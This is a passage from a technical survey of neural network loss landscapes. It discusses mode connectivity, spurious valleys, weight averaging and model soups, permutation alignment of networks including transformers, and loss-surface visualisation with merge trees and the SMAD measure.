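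They also divided the length of the shortest low-loss path between two SGD solutions by the straight-line distance between them. In networks with one hidden layer, this ratio fell towards 1 as width increased. This is probably because SGD left most neurons close to zero, so the solutions rarely interfered with each other.

Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, found a similar shape in a simpler model, using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. A solution in this model is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and each random training constraint forbids a cap of that sphere. With as many constraints as weights and caps of a particular size, the shortest arc between two typical solutions crosses a forbidden cap. But the shortest arcs from a rare group of solutions, those far from every cap,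 reach almost all the others without crossing one.

These central solutions are also flat, in the sense that their weights can move further before breaking a constraint. In this model, local flatness therefore identifies the points that connect the region. When the number of constraints per weight increases, the region loses its simple star shape.

### Disconnected regions and spurious valleys

*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) studies a worse kind of disconnection, in which a separate piece of a low-loss region contains no global minimum. A training run that starts in one of these spurious valleys and only goes downhill can never reach the lowest loss. The two-weight network has no spurious valleys, since both of its branches reach zero loss.

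Venturi and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden neurons as training examples. They also proved that for any fixed width, with ReLU or sigmoid neurons and at least two input dimensions, some data distribution produces arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. The results are compatible because they chose the distribution after fixing the width, so it could contain more distinct inputs than the network has neurons.

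Such distributions are worst cases. Venturi and colleagues also showed that, for ReLU-type neurons with random starting weights, there is probably a path from those weights to near the best possible loss along which the loss never rises. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

For any width h, Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset of more than 3h examples on which the global minima are disconnected. One solution uses only two neurons, one of which has a negative outgoing weight. The other uses all h neurons, all with positive outgoing weights. On any path between them, some outgoing weight must reach zero while the others are still positive, and at that point the network cannot fit the data perfectly. The second solution needs every neuron and is not dropout stable, so the example does not contradict their theorem. It shows that connectivity depends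 on which solutions training reaches as well as on the network's size.

### The widths in theory and in practice

The table compares the main sources of idle neurons, using CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images with 3,072 input numbers each) as the test case.

| Source of idle neurons | Networks covered | Width needed | On CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical neurons | One hidden ReLU layer | Exponential in the number of inputs | 2³⁰⁷² times as many neurons to halve the bound |
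| Linear dependence between neurons | Fully connected, any depth, no plain ReLU | More neurons than training examples | 50,001 neurons in the first layer |
| Neurons that behave like independent draws | At least three hidden layers, first and last weights fixed | Much larger than the number of inputs | Many thousands of neurons per layer |
| Removable neurons, by assumption | ReLU, any depth | No fixed width | Needs a check on each trained network |

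A fully connected first layer of 50,001 neurons would have about 154 million weights on CIFAR-10 images, more than the total in most of the image classifiers for which researchers have found paths. With 512 neurons per layer, the square root in Shevchenko and Mondelli's bound for deep networks is about 2.5 before the constants, so the bound does not guarantee low loss. The networks in the experiments are mostly convolutional, and many use plain ReLUs, so Nguyen's theorem would not cover them even if their first layers had 50,001 neurons. Huang and Deng describe the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier for theories of this kind.

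Dropout stability is the most plausible explanation at practical widths, because researchers can test for it and some ordinary networks pass. But it leaves open why training produces so many neurons that the network doesn't need, and the existing answer covers only very wide networks under simplified training. It also doesn't explain why a path of two segments is often enough to connect solutions in deep networks, since the general construction needs more segments with every layer.

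The theorems that don't need such an assumption explain little about generalisation. Nguyen's theorem holds even for random labels, and where it applies, networks that memorise and networks that generalise are in the same connected region.

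## When is a straight line between two networks enough?

Researchers have found curved low-loss paths between many pairs of trained networks, but the straight line between two separately trained networks usually passes through networks that do no better than guessing. A straight low-loss path is useful because its midpoint is the average of the two networks' weights, so averaging them gives a third network that works. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes two known ways to get a pair of networks joined by such a path. One is to train a network for a while, copy it and finish training the copies separately. The other is to train two networks independently and then reorder the neurons of one to match those of the other.

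### Splitting one training run

Frankle and colleagues measured how much training two networks must share before a straight line connects them:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies, and train each to the end with a different order of examples and different random changes to the images.
3. Measure the barrier in error, using 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies.
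4. Repeat for larger values of k, averaging nine pairs of runs each time.

When k is 0, the copies share only their starting weights. This was enough for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, where the error along the line rose by less than one percentage point. For every larger network, it rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier in test error shrank when the copies also shared a little training, and the table shows when it fell below Frankle and colleagues' 2-point limit.

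| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% (1,000 steps) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% (2,000 steps) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

On ImageNet the barrier in training error was slightly higher. ResNet-50 needed a later split to remove it, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at every split point tested.

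Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result without any change in the landscape around them. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after each split on CIFAR-10 and trained the copies for the full number of steps. The barriers hardly changed, so the result depends on where the network is when the runs separate.

The same test also predicted whether pruned networks train well. Frankle and colleagues removed most of a trained network's weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. The pruned network came within 0.2 percentage points of the full network's accuracy in the five settings where two such runs ended up linearly connected, and fell 2.4 to 3.2 points short in the other four.

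A training run can also be split into many copies. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied the shape whose corners are the finished copies. If the split comes late enough, the network at the centre of this shape performs better than the networks at its corners. With more than 300 copies of a LeNet, the shape had as many dimensions as that number of corners allows, far more than the ten that Benton and colleagues found between independently trained networks. The number of dimensions showed no sign of levelling off as copies were added. However, a good centre does not guarantee low loss everywhere inside the shape.

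### Why fine-tuned copies can be averaged

Fine-tuning a pretrained model amounts to a very late split. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give two reasons why averaging the results usually works. Each neuron keeps roughly the role it had in the pretrained model, so the average combines neurons that do the same job. The copies also stay close together. If θ₁ and θ₂ are their weights and C is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss between them, then

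loss of the average − average of the losses ≤ (C/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Halving the distance therefore cuts the possible rise in loss to a quarter. In the two-weight network, the loss also rises less along a shorter line. It peaks at 0.016 on the line from (1, 1) to (2, ½) and at 12.4 on the line from (4, ¼) to (¼, 4). Nobody knows C for a large network, so the bound explains the effect but can't predict how far fine-tuning can go before averaging fails.

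The best-known use of linear connectivity is the model soup, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022. They fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model with different training settings and averaged the weights. The averaged model set a new record for accuracy on ImageNet. A soup takes no more computation to run than one model, whereas an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten models has to run all ten on every input. Stochastic weight averaging (Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) averages the weights from several points along a single training run. Developers of language models now also merge copies fine-tuned for different tasks, but fine-tuned copies are not always linearly connected, so each merged model needs testing.

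### The same network in a different order

Independently trained networks don't share this history. In the two-weight network, a barrier separates (1, 1) from (−1, −1), but flipping both signs in one solution turns it into the other, so the barrier vanishes. This is the simplest case of alignment, which replaces one network with a copy that computes the same function and is closer to the other network.

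The sign flip doesn't work for ReLU neurons, because a ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently, but reordering neurons works for any activation function. In the wider network with two hidden neurons, the solutions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) compute the same function with different neurons. Their average, (½, ½, ½, ½), outputs ¼ + ¼ = ½ instead of 1, so the loss is 0.25. Swapping the neurons of one solution removes the barrier.

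Large networks have an enormous number of such copies. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings for a fully connected network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50.

In some networks, reordering the neurons can move a solution between regions that no path connects. If we replace the weights a and b with square matrices, the solutions form two disconnected pieces, one for each sign of a determinant. Zhao and colleagues show that swapping two hidden neurons reverses this sign, so with at least two hidden neurons, reordering can bring any two solutions into the same piece.

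Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that something similar holds for trained networks in general. They proposed that if the network is wide enough, almost any solution SGD finds can be reordered so that the straight line to another solution has almost no barrier. They wanted ensembles that need only one network at run time, which requires solutions that compute different functions but lie in one basin. They searched for good orderings by simulated annealing, a form of random trial and error that gradually becomes more selective. The barrier almost disappeared for very wide, shallow networks trained on handwritten digits, but grew sharply with depth.

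*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the conjecture. In the weaker version, any two networks can be linearly connected by reordering the neurons of one of them, while the stronger version requires one ordering of each network that works for all the others at once. Reordered copies of networks B and C may each be linearly connected to A and still have a barrier between them, so aligning networks in pairs is not enough to show that all solutions lie in a single basin.

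### Finding the order

Git Re-Basin made the search practical. Its main method, weight matching, looks for the ordering that brings network B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, so this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights.

For example, suppose two neurons in A have incoming weights (2, 0) and (0, 1), and two in B have (0.1, 1.1) and (1.9, 0.2). Pairing them in the given order scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and swapping B's neurons scores 3.8 + 1.1 = 4.9, so weight matching swaps them. Fast algorithms solve this problem exactly for a single layer. In a deeper network, reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best overall order is then NP-hard. Their algorithm settles for a good one:

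1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Choose a layer, hold the others fixed, and find its best order from its incoming and outgoing weights.
3. Do the same for the other layers in random order.
4. Repeat until no layer changes.

Weight matching takes seconds to minutes and uses no data. Two alternatives use data. One matches neurons that respond similarly to the training examples, and the other reorders neurons by gradient descent to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. The gradient method gave the lowest barriers but took much more computation, and weight matching came surprisingly close.

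Each of the three methods reduced the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits to zero. On CIFAR-10, the barrier fell to zero only for very wide networks. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, weight matching needs a ResNet-20 with 32 times the usual width to reach zero, which means roughly 280 million weights instead of 274,000. On ImageNet, with a network of ordinary size, the barrier fell by 67%.

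Averaging matched networks can also combine what they learned from different data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNet-20s on parts of CIFAR-100 chosen so that each network saw mostly the classes the other rarely saw. After alignment, the average of the two networks had a lower test loss than either one, but it was no more accurate and did worse than an ensemble.

### Why deep averages fail

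Barriers between ordinary deep networks stayed high even when their neurons were well matched. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) traced much of this to variance collapse, in which the averaged network's neurons respond less and less, from layer to layer, to differences between inputs.

A short calculation shows how it starts. In the first layer, a neuron of the averaged network has as its input signal the average of the matched neurons' signals, X₁ and X₂. If both signals have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, then

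variance of the average = (0.5 + 0.5ρ) × variance of X₁

Perfectly matched neurons would have ρ = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues typically measured about 0.4 after alignment, which means that about 70% of the variance remains. If every layer lost another 30%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but measurements show the same trend. By the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance had fallen more than tenfold, and in a network with 35 fully connected layers it was almost zero. The final layers then receive nearly the same signal for every input, so they cannot distinguish images.

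REPAIR rescales and shifts each neuron's signal so that its mean and standard deviation equal the weighted averages of those in the two original networks. If the signals of two matched first-layer neurons have a correlation of 0.4, the scaling factor halfway between the networks is about 1.2. On ImageNet, this correction cut the barrier between aligned ResNet-50s from 76 points to 20. Between ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, it cut the barrier to 1.5 points, compared with 16 for a strong earlier alignment method by Singh and Jaggi.

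The choice of normalisation layer matters for the same reason. Git Re-Basin's successful ResNets used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals for each input and so probably offsets some of the collapse. The usual batch normalisation relies on statistics stored during training, which no longer fit the averaged network. REPAIR makes alignment work with batch normalisation and with no normalisation.

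However, the corrected networks no longer lie on the straight line. Rescaling is equivalent to changing the weights, so the corrected networks form a curve from one solution to the other. Finding this curve takes a few statistics from the training data instead of a long search. REPAIR is therefore good evidence that aligned networks are easy to connect, but weaker evidence that they share a basin. The rescaling step in Tian and colleagues' path-finding method corrects a similar loss of scale.

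### Extreme width without reordering

If networks are wide enough, their neurons may not need reordering before the weights are averaged. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* compares averages of independently trained networks with and without weight matching, at 16 times the usual width for the fully connected and VGG-11 networks and 32 times for ResNet-20. The table shows the drop in test accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points.

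| Network | Dataset | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | Images of clothing | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Results varied a lot between the three merges in each setting, so the table is not good evidence that matching does harm. Randomly reordering the neurons before averaging also left accuracy high. But Ainsworth and colleagues reported no barrier for aligned ResNet-20s at the same width, so training details probably matter too.

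Averaging can work without alignment, as the example with two hidden neurons shows. The average of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) outputs ½, exactly ¼ of the sum of the two networks' outputs. In a wide network with L layers, the midpoint similarly outputs about (½)ᴸ times the sum, so it picks the same classes as an ensemble of the two networks. With 11 layers the factor is 1/2,048, which makes the class scores tiny and the predicted probabilities almost uniform, so the loss is high even though the decisions are good. Multiplying the scores by a suitable constant, estimated in the experiments from a fifth of the test set, brings the loss barrier close to zero.

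For a straight line to work here, the two networks must use different parts of each layer so that they don't interfere. Strong weight decay encourages this by concentrating each layer's weights in a few directions, and two small sets of directions rarely overlap in a very wide layer. With weaker weight decay, the networks were no longer linearly connected. Lin and colleagues explained their star-shaped regions in a similar way, arguing that spare neurons keep solutions from conflicting.

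Without the extra constant, however, a loss barrier remains. The experiments show only that accuracy stays high along the line, which is weaker than showing that the two networks share a low-loss basin.

### A small gain near the ends

Networks on the straight line between two aligned networks can have higher test accuracy than the two at its ends. *BUMP* ("Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak") reports tests on 50 pairs of ResNet-20s at each of several widths, trained on CIFAR-10 and aligned by weight matching. Despite the name, the gain appears close to the original networks, not in the middle. For networks of 16 times the usual width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average. The gain was 0.05 points at four times the usual width and negligible at the usual width, where large barriers remained after alignment.

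The gain depends on the direction of the move. Moving the same distance towards a random point barely changed accuracy (−0.002 points), and moving towards an unaligned network lowered it by 0.07 points. Reversing the change for a random half of the weights also removed the gain. There are therefore slightly better networks near a solution, but finding them required knowing the position of a distant solution. The effect is tiny for finished networks and larger for damaged ones, reaching about 1.5 points in networks with 95% of their weights removed.

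### Transformers

A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Each layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Li and Shen use several weight symmetries of this design:

- **Reordering.** The neurons in a feed-forward block can change places, and so can the heads in an attention layer.
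- **Changes within a head.** A head decides where to attend by multiplying two weight matrices together, the query and key matrices. Any invertible change to one cancels out if the other undergoes the matching inverse change. The matrices that carry the information forward allow the same trade. In the two-weight network, the equivalent is multiplying a by a number and dividing b by it.
- **Rotating the residual stream.** All layers can read and write in a rotated set of coordinates, once the learned scales of the normalisation layers have moved into neighbouring weights.

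A network's symmetries depend on the details of its architecture. Many current language models encode word positions by rotating the queries and keys. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that this leaves far fewer symmetries within a head. For a head with 64 dimensions, the query–key symmetry has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096.

Tran and colleagues also looked for linear connectivity in image and language transformers, using an extension of weight matching. They usually found connectivity when they restarted and retrained only the first attention layer from different random weights. When they retrained the whole model, they found it only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or three large text collections.

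Their matching may have failed because it compares weights without testing how well the merged model works. Weight matching also barely helped in Li and Shen's experiments, where it lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million weights, from 6.28 to 6.04. Theus and colleagues (2025) instead trained the alignment to reduce the loss along the line. According to *BUMP*, this was the first demonstration of linear mode connectivity in transformers, although Tran and colleagues object that the alignment omits the symmetries within an attention head.

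Li and Shen include those symmetries and adjust both models:

1. Reorder the heads and neurons by weight matching, and keep that order.
2. Draw a random point on the line between the two models and a batch of text.
3. Compute the loss of the merged model at that point.
4. Adjust the rotations and within-head changes of both models to lower this loss, leaving each model's own function unchanged.
5. Repeat for tens of thousands of steps.

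The table shows loss barriers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each Pythia pair is two models trained on nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for one of them. The OLMo pair is an open seven-billion-weight model and its twin.

| Pair | No alignment | Theus and colleagues' method | Li and Shen | Rise in perplexity after Li and Shen's alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 20% |
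| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 45% |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 26% |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 | 360% |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. A barrier of 0.18 multiplies perplexity by about 1.20, whereas the original barrier of 6.28 multiplied it by more than 500. For OLMo-7B, the merged model at the worst point still has a perplexity about 4.6 times that of the originals. Size alone doesn't explain this larger increase, because the barrier for a Pythia pair with 6.9 billion weights was only 0.18. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and optimisation contribute, but don't separate their effects.

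The low barriers are also partly specific to WikiText, since Li and Shen trained the alignment on text from the same collection. A tenth of the way along the line between the Pythia-1B models, alignment lowered perplexity from 23.8 to 13.0. The models themselves had a perplexity of 17.7, so the search had probably also adapted the merged models to WikiText. On other tasks the merged models did much worse than the originals. At 1B, accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 56.7% to 37.2%, only 8 points above averaging without alignment. A barrier measured on the models' original training text could be much higher than 0.23.

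Larger barriers remained between image transformers. In the largest pair, the networks had ImageNet accuracies of 86% and 83%, and accuracy fell to 69% at the lowest point on the aligned line between them. This is much better than on the unaligned line, where accuracy fell below 0.1%, but the drop is still far larger than the 2 points that Frankle and colleagues allowed.

### How much of a barrier comes from the coordinates?

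The straight line from (1, 1) to its rescaled copy (10, 0.1) peaks at a loss of 4.1. A raw barrier, like raw sharpness, therefore depends on which of many equivalent copies training reached. A fairer measure is the lowest barrier over all copies of both networks. The drop from 6.28 to 0.18 shows how misleading the raw barrier can be, even if some of the drop comes from adaptation to WikiText.

As with curved paths, every reported barrier is only an upper bound, and Li and Shen show how loose that bound can be. They prove that adjusting both models allows no alignments that adjusting one doesn't. Yet adjusting both lowered the Pythia-160M barrier from 0.27 to 0.18, purely because the search worked better. The remaining barriers for OLMo-7B and the image transformers may also be partly due to imperfect search.

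Some barriers seem to remain after any reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two solutions that no reordering can connect by a low-loss line, although SGD would not normally find them. The evidence for trained networks is less conclusive. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks after reordering, and suggests that SGD with a large learning rate finds solutions that differ by more than reordering. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) notes that barriers also remain between narrower ResNets, and examines the weaker possibility that the solutions form a star-shaped region. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu show theoretically that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the barrier after reordering falls,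 rises and then falls again as width increases, a pattern known as double descent.

Jordan and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.4 between matched neurons, which is another reason to expect real barriers at ordinary widths. If independently trained networks were reordered copies, the correlation would be 1. Reordering can put similar neurons in the same place, but it can't make two networks learn the same features. Ainsworth and colleagues also suspect that reordering is only part of the answer for narrow networks, and that other relations between the networks' layers, such as general linear ones, account for the rest.

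## How can the landscape be mapped beyond single paths?

Barriers describe the landscape along one path at a time. To cover a wider area, researchers plot the loss on a flat slice through weight space or record which low-loss regions join as the loss threshold rises. Both approaches leave out nearly all of the landscape, so the results depend on the part they include.

### Pictures of a slice

A slice needs a trained network with weights θ* and two directions, δ and η, each a list as long as the list of weights. Every point (α, β) in the picture is a network, and its height is the loss

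f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

Random directions are the simplest choice, but they make a network with small weights look sharper than an equivalent one with large weights, because a step of fixed length is a bigger relative change to small weights. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) showed how misleading this can be. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wider without weight decay but sharper with it, although it did better on new data in both cases. Weight decay had shrunk the small-batch weights further because small batches mean more updates. The network used batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights, so the difference in size didn't affect its predictions.

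Their remedy is filter normalisation, which draws a random direction and rescales each filter's part of it to the length of the matching filter in the network. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron's output in a fully connected layer. Adaptive sharpness uses a similar idea. In the normalised plots, the small-batch and large-batch solutions looked much more alike, and the flatter-looking ones had lower test error.

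The best-known of these pictures compare a 56-layer ResNet with and without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. Removing them turns a smooth surface into a jagged one. In *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Li and Zhan (2024) checked the code and found that the jagged parts lay almost entirely above the loss of random guessing. A 110-layer version without skip connections reached only 10.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Random slices around well-trained networks of standard designs nearly always showed a single smooth basin. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) also saw smooth, convex-looking surfaces around networks trained to satisfy physical equations.

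But a smooth bowl in a random slice is weak evidence of a simple landscape. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose a network has a million weights, with curvature 100 in 200 directions, −100 in 100 directions, and zero in the rest. The average is 0.01, so almost every random slice curves gently upwards, even though the loss curves steeply downwards in 100 directions. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the same warning about their own plots. They also computed the extreme eigenvalues at each plotted point, and found that the convex-looking areas had little negative curvature.

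Random slices also miss the route that training takes, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to it. Li, Li and Zhan measured angles of 89.75° to 90.25° between random directions and directions that lower the loss. To plot training runs, Li, Xu and colleagues instead used the two directions along which the weights had moved most, which captured 40% to 90% of the variation in the path.

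A slice can also be a plane through three chosen networks. In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) drew planes through separately trained solutions, which appeared as low-loss areas separated by high-loss barriers. When they replaced one of the three solutions with a midpoint optimised for low loss, the plane showed a low-loss route between two such solutions. Both pictures are accurate, but the first cannot show a connection that runs outside its plane.

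### Slices that contain any chosen pattern

Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, searched for slices that match a given black-and-white image:

1. Define a plane by three trainable weight vectors: a corner, a step to the right and a step up.
2. Treat each pixel, usually in a 50 × 50 grid, as the network at that position on the plane.
3. Adjust the three vectors so that the loss is low at black pixels and high at white ones.

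The search worked for every pattern of reasonable size that the researchers tried, using small convolutional networks on images of clothing and on CIFAR-10. Random patterns were harder to fit when the network used batch normalisation, which the researchers took as evidence of a smoother landscape.

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern* that, for any dataset and any smooth two-dimensional pattern, a large enough network has a slice of its loss surface that approximates the pattern. Their construction sets the first layer's weights to zero, so that the network ignores its input, and uses two of that layer's biases as the pattern's coordinates. The remaining layers can approximate any smooth function of these coordinates, so they can make the loss follow the pattern. The networks in this slice are useless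 as classifiers, but a second construction places the pattern around a point whose loss is close to the global minimum.

A striking slice is therefore evidence about the whole landscape only if we know how the directions were chosen and that the choice could not have favoured the result. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn against training networks so that a low-dimensional slice of the loss has a particular shape, because a network could meet that goal without changing how it handles its inputs.

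### The wedge model

Fort and Jastrzebski proposed that, at large scale, the low-loss region consists of many intersecting "wedges". Each wedge extends a long way in most directions and is thin in a few, which they call its short directions. In their toy model with D weights, each wedge extends along n of the D axes. The loss is the distance to the nearest wedge, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the D − n weights smallest in magnitude.

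With three weights and two-dimensional wedges, the wedges are the three planes that each contain two of the axes. The points (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3) are on different planes, so both have zero loss. Their midpoint is (1.5, 2, 1.5), where the loss is 1.5. But the route through (0, 2, 0), which is on both planes, stays at zero loss. The model therefore reproduces both the barrier on the straight line and the low-loss path around it.

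The wedge model also explains why random slices look like bowls. At a point on a wedge with 300 short directions in a space of a million weights, a random step of length 1 has a component of about √(300/1,000,000) = 0.017 along the short directions. This component varies by only a few per cent from one random step to another, so the loss seems to rise equally in every direction, although the wedge is flat in 999,700 directions.

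The model predicted that a path should have more short directions in its middle, where two wedges intersect, than at its ends. Fort and Jastrzebski found this in a small convolutional network whose solutions had about 300 short directions when trained on images of clothing. They also joined up to 11 solutions through a shared low-loss surface, two years before Benton and colleagues built their simplexes. Higher learning rates, smaller batches, and moderate dropout or weight penalty all led to wider low-loss areas. When the learning rate was high enough to move the network between wedges, averaging weights from one training run gave a worse network than a single snapshot.

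These tests support the idea that low-loss regions are extended and intersect, but not the model's exact geometry. Fort and Jastrzebski built the model to fit known results, and connectivity follows from its construction. All the toy wedges pass through the origin, so the model has zero loss there, whereas a real network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input.

### Merge trees

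A merge tree records how low-loss regions appear and join, and needs no picture. It is an old tool in data visualisation, but Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard note that it has not been popular in machine learning. To build one from a sample of networks, each linked to its neighbours, an algorithm goes through the networks from the lowest loss to the highest:

1. If none of a network's neighbours is already in a region, the network is a minimum and starts a new branch.
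2. If its neighbours belong to one region, it joins that region.
3. If its neighbours belong to different regions, those regions merge there, and the algorithm records the loss as the height of a saddle.

An invented example has a single weight and three valleys, A, B and C, in that order. Their lowest losses are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The ridge between A and B reaches a loss of 0.6, the ridge between B and C reaches 0.9, and the loss rises to 1.5 at both edges.

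| Loss threshold | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Region A appears |
| 0.2 | Region C appears |
| 0.4 | Region B appears |
| 0.6 | A and B join, and the branch of B ends |
| 0.9 | C joins them, and the branch of C ends |

When two regions join, the branch with the higher minimum ends. Its persistence is the height at which it ends minus the height at which it began, which is 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C. Low persistence indicates a shallow dent, which may be only noise, and high persistence indicates a deep valley behind a high ridge.

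Squeezing valley B to a tenth of its width multiplies the curvature at its bottom by 100 but leaves its persistence at 0.2. Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness also does not apply to the merge tree of a full landscape, because a smooth change of coordinates alters neither the heights nor which regions touch.

However, researchers compute merge trees on slices, and the choice of slice depends on the coordinates. Regions that are connected in the full landscape can look separate in a slice, because the path between them may leave it. Regions that are separate in the full landscape also look separate in the slice, unless the sampled points miss a narrow ridge. A minimum in a slice may not be a minimum of the full landscape, since the loss may fall in some direction outside the slice.

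### Landscaper

*Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that samples the loss on a grid around one trained network, along the two to five directions in which it curves most, and builds a merge tree from the samples. In some networks that predict chemical reactions, valleys that looked separate in three dimensions were connected in five.

Their summary measure is the saddle–minimum average distance (SMAD):

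SMAD = average over all minima of (p/R) × (w/N)

Here p is the height from a minimum to the first saddle where its region merges with another, R is the range of losses on the grid, w is the number of sampled points in the minimum's valley, and N is the total number of sampled points. Chen and colleagues interpret a low SMAD as a sign of a smooth, well-connected landscape. In the three-valley example, p is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, and R is 1.4. If the valleys hold 8, 4 and 8 of 20 points, SMAD is about 0.12.

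A low SMAD doesn't always mean a simple landscape, though. If valley B fills in, A's valley grows to 12 points and its first saddle is at 0.9, so SMAD rises to about 0.27 even though the landscape is simpler. The shares w/N add up to at most 1, so a slice with 100 minima can't score above 0.01, however rough it is.

Chen and colleagues compared SMAD with curvature or test performance in several kinds of network:

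- **Skip connections.** A 20-layer ResNet had an average SMAD about 40 times lower with skip connections than without. Without them, the standard deviation across random seeds was larger than the average.
- **Underfitting and overfitting.** A well-trained convolutional network scored 0.13, an undertrained one 0.23 and an overfitted one 0.29. The overfitted network had the highest SMAD although its test accuracy (55%) was better than the undertrained one's (49%).
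- **Language models.** In one copy of BERT, the Hessian trace rose tenfold between training steps 20,000 and 40,000 while SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065. Chen and colleagues conclude that the landscape became sharper but simpler. Part of the fall may come from the formula, because sharper curvature raises the range R on a fixed grid, and a larger R lowers SMAD.
- **Molecules.** Two network designs predicted ten properties of small molecules. Differences in Hessian trace tracked the differences in error (rank correlation −0.77), and differences in SMAD did not.
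- **Catalysts.** Across six versions of a network that predicts how catalysts steer reactions, SMAD had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the error on new laboratory data.

The catalyst result is the best evidence that SMAD predicts performance, but ordinary test error did almost as well. From the published figures, the models' ordinary test error, measured on data like their training data, has a rank correlation of about 0.90 with their error on the new data. Chen and colleagues also predicted each model's new-data error from the other five models, and adding SMAD to ordinary test error cut the typical mistake from 0.135 to 0.020. However, guessing the average of the other five would give a mistake of about 0.04, so the predictions from test error alone were poor to begin with. Six models are too few to settle whether SMAD adds anything.

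SMAD also describes only the area around one network, so it is not fully global. Its slices follow the steepest directions, whereas low-loss paths leave a solution along flat ones. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (Geniesse, Chen and colleagues, 2026) redraws merge trees as a series of valleys and reports that better-performing models have simpler topology. This result is a correlation between trained models, not a test of prediction.

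### Maps of several solutions

Showing how solutions are related requires several trained networks. *LossLens* (2024) draws them as a graph that links every pair of models and places those with similar outputs, as measured by CKA, close together. It also gives each model's sharpness and curvature and shows the loss around it. The aim is to help researchers examine their models and find clusters among them.

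Distance on this map differs from distance in weight space. Copies of a network with reordered neurons share one point on the map, even if the straight line between their weights crosses a high loss barrier.

In *GlobScope*, Mustaq and Tricoche (2026) instead train an autoencoder to compress all of each network's weights into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each point on the resulting map decodes to a complete network, whose loss is the map's height at that point. They use a merge tree to summarise the valleys. The networks include a small fully connected one for handwritten digits, a 56-layer ResNet and convolutional networks with nearly five million weights.

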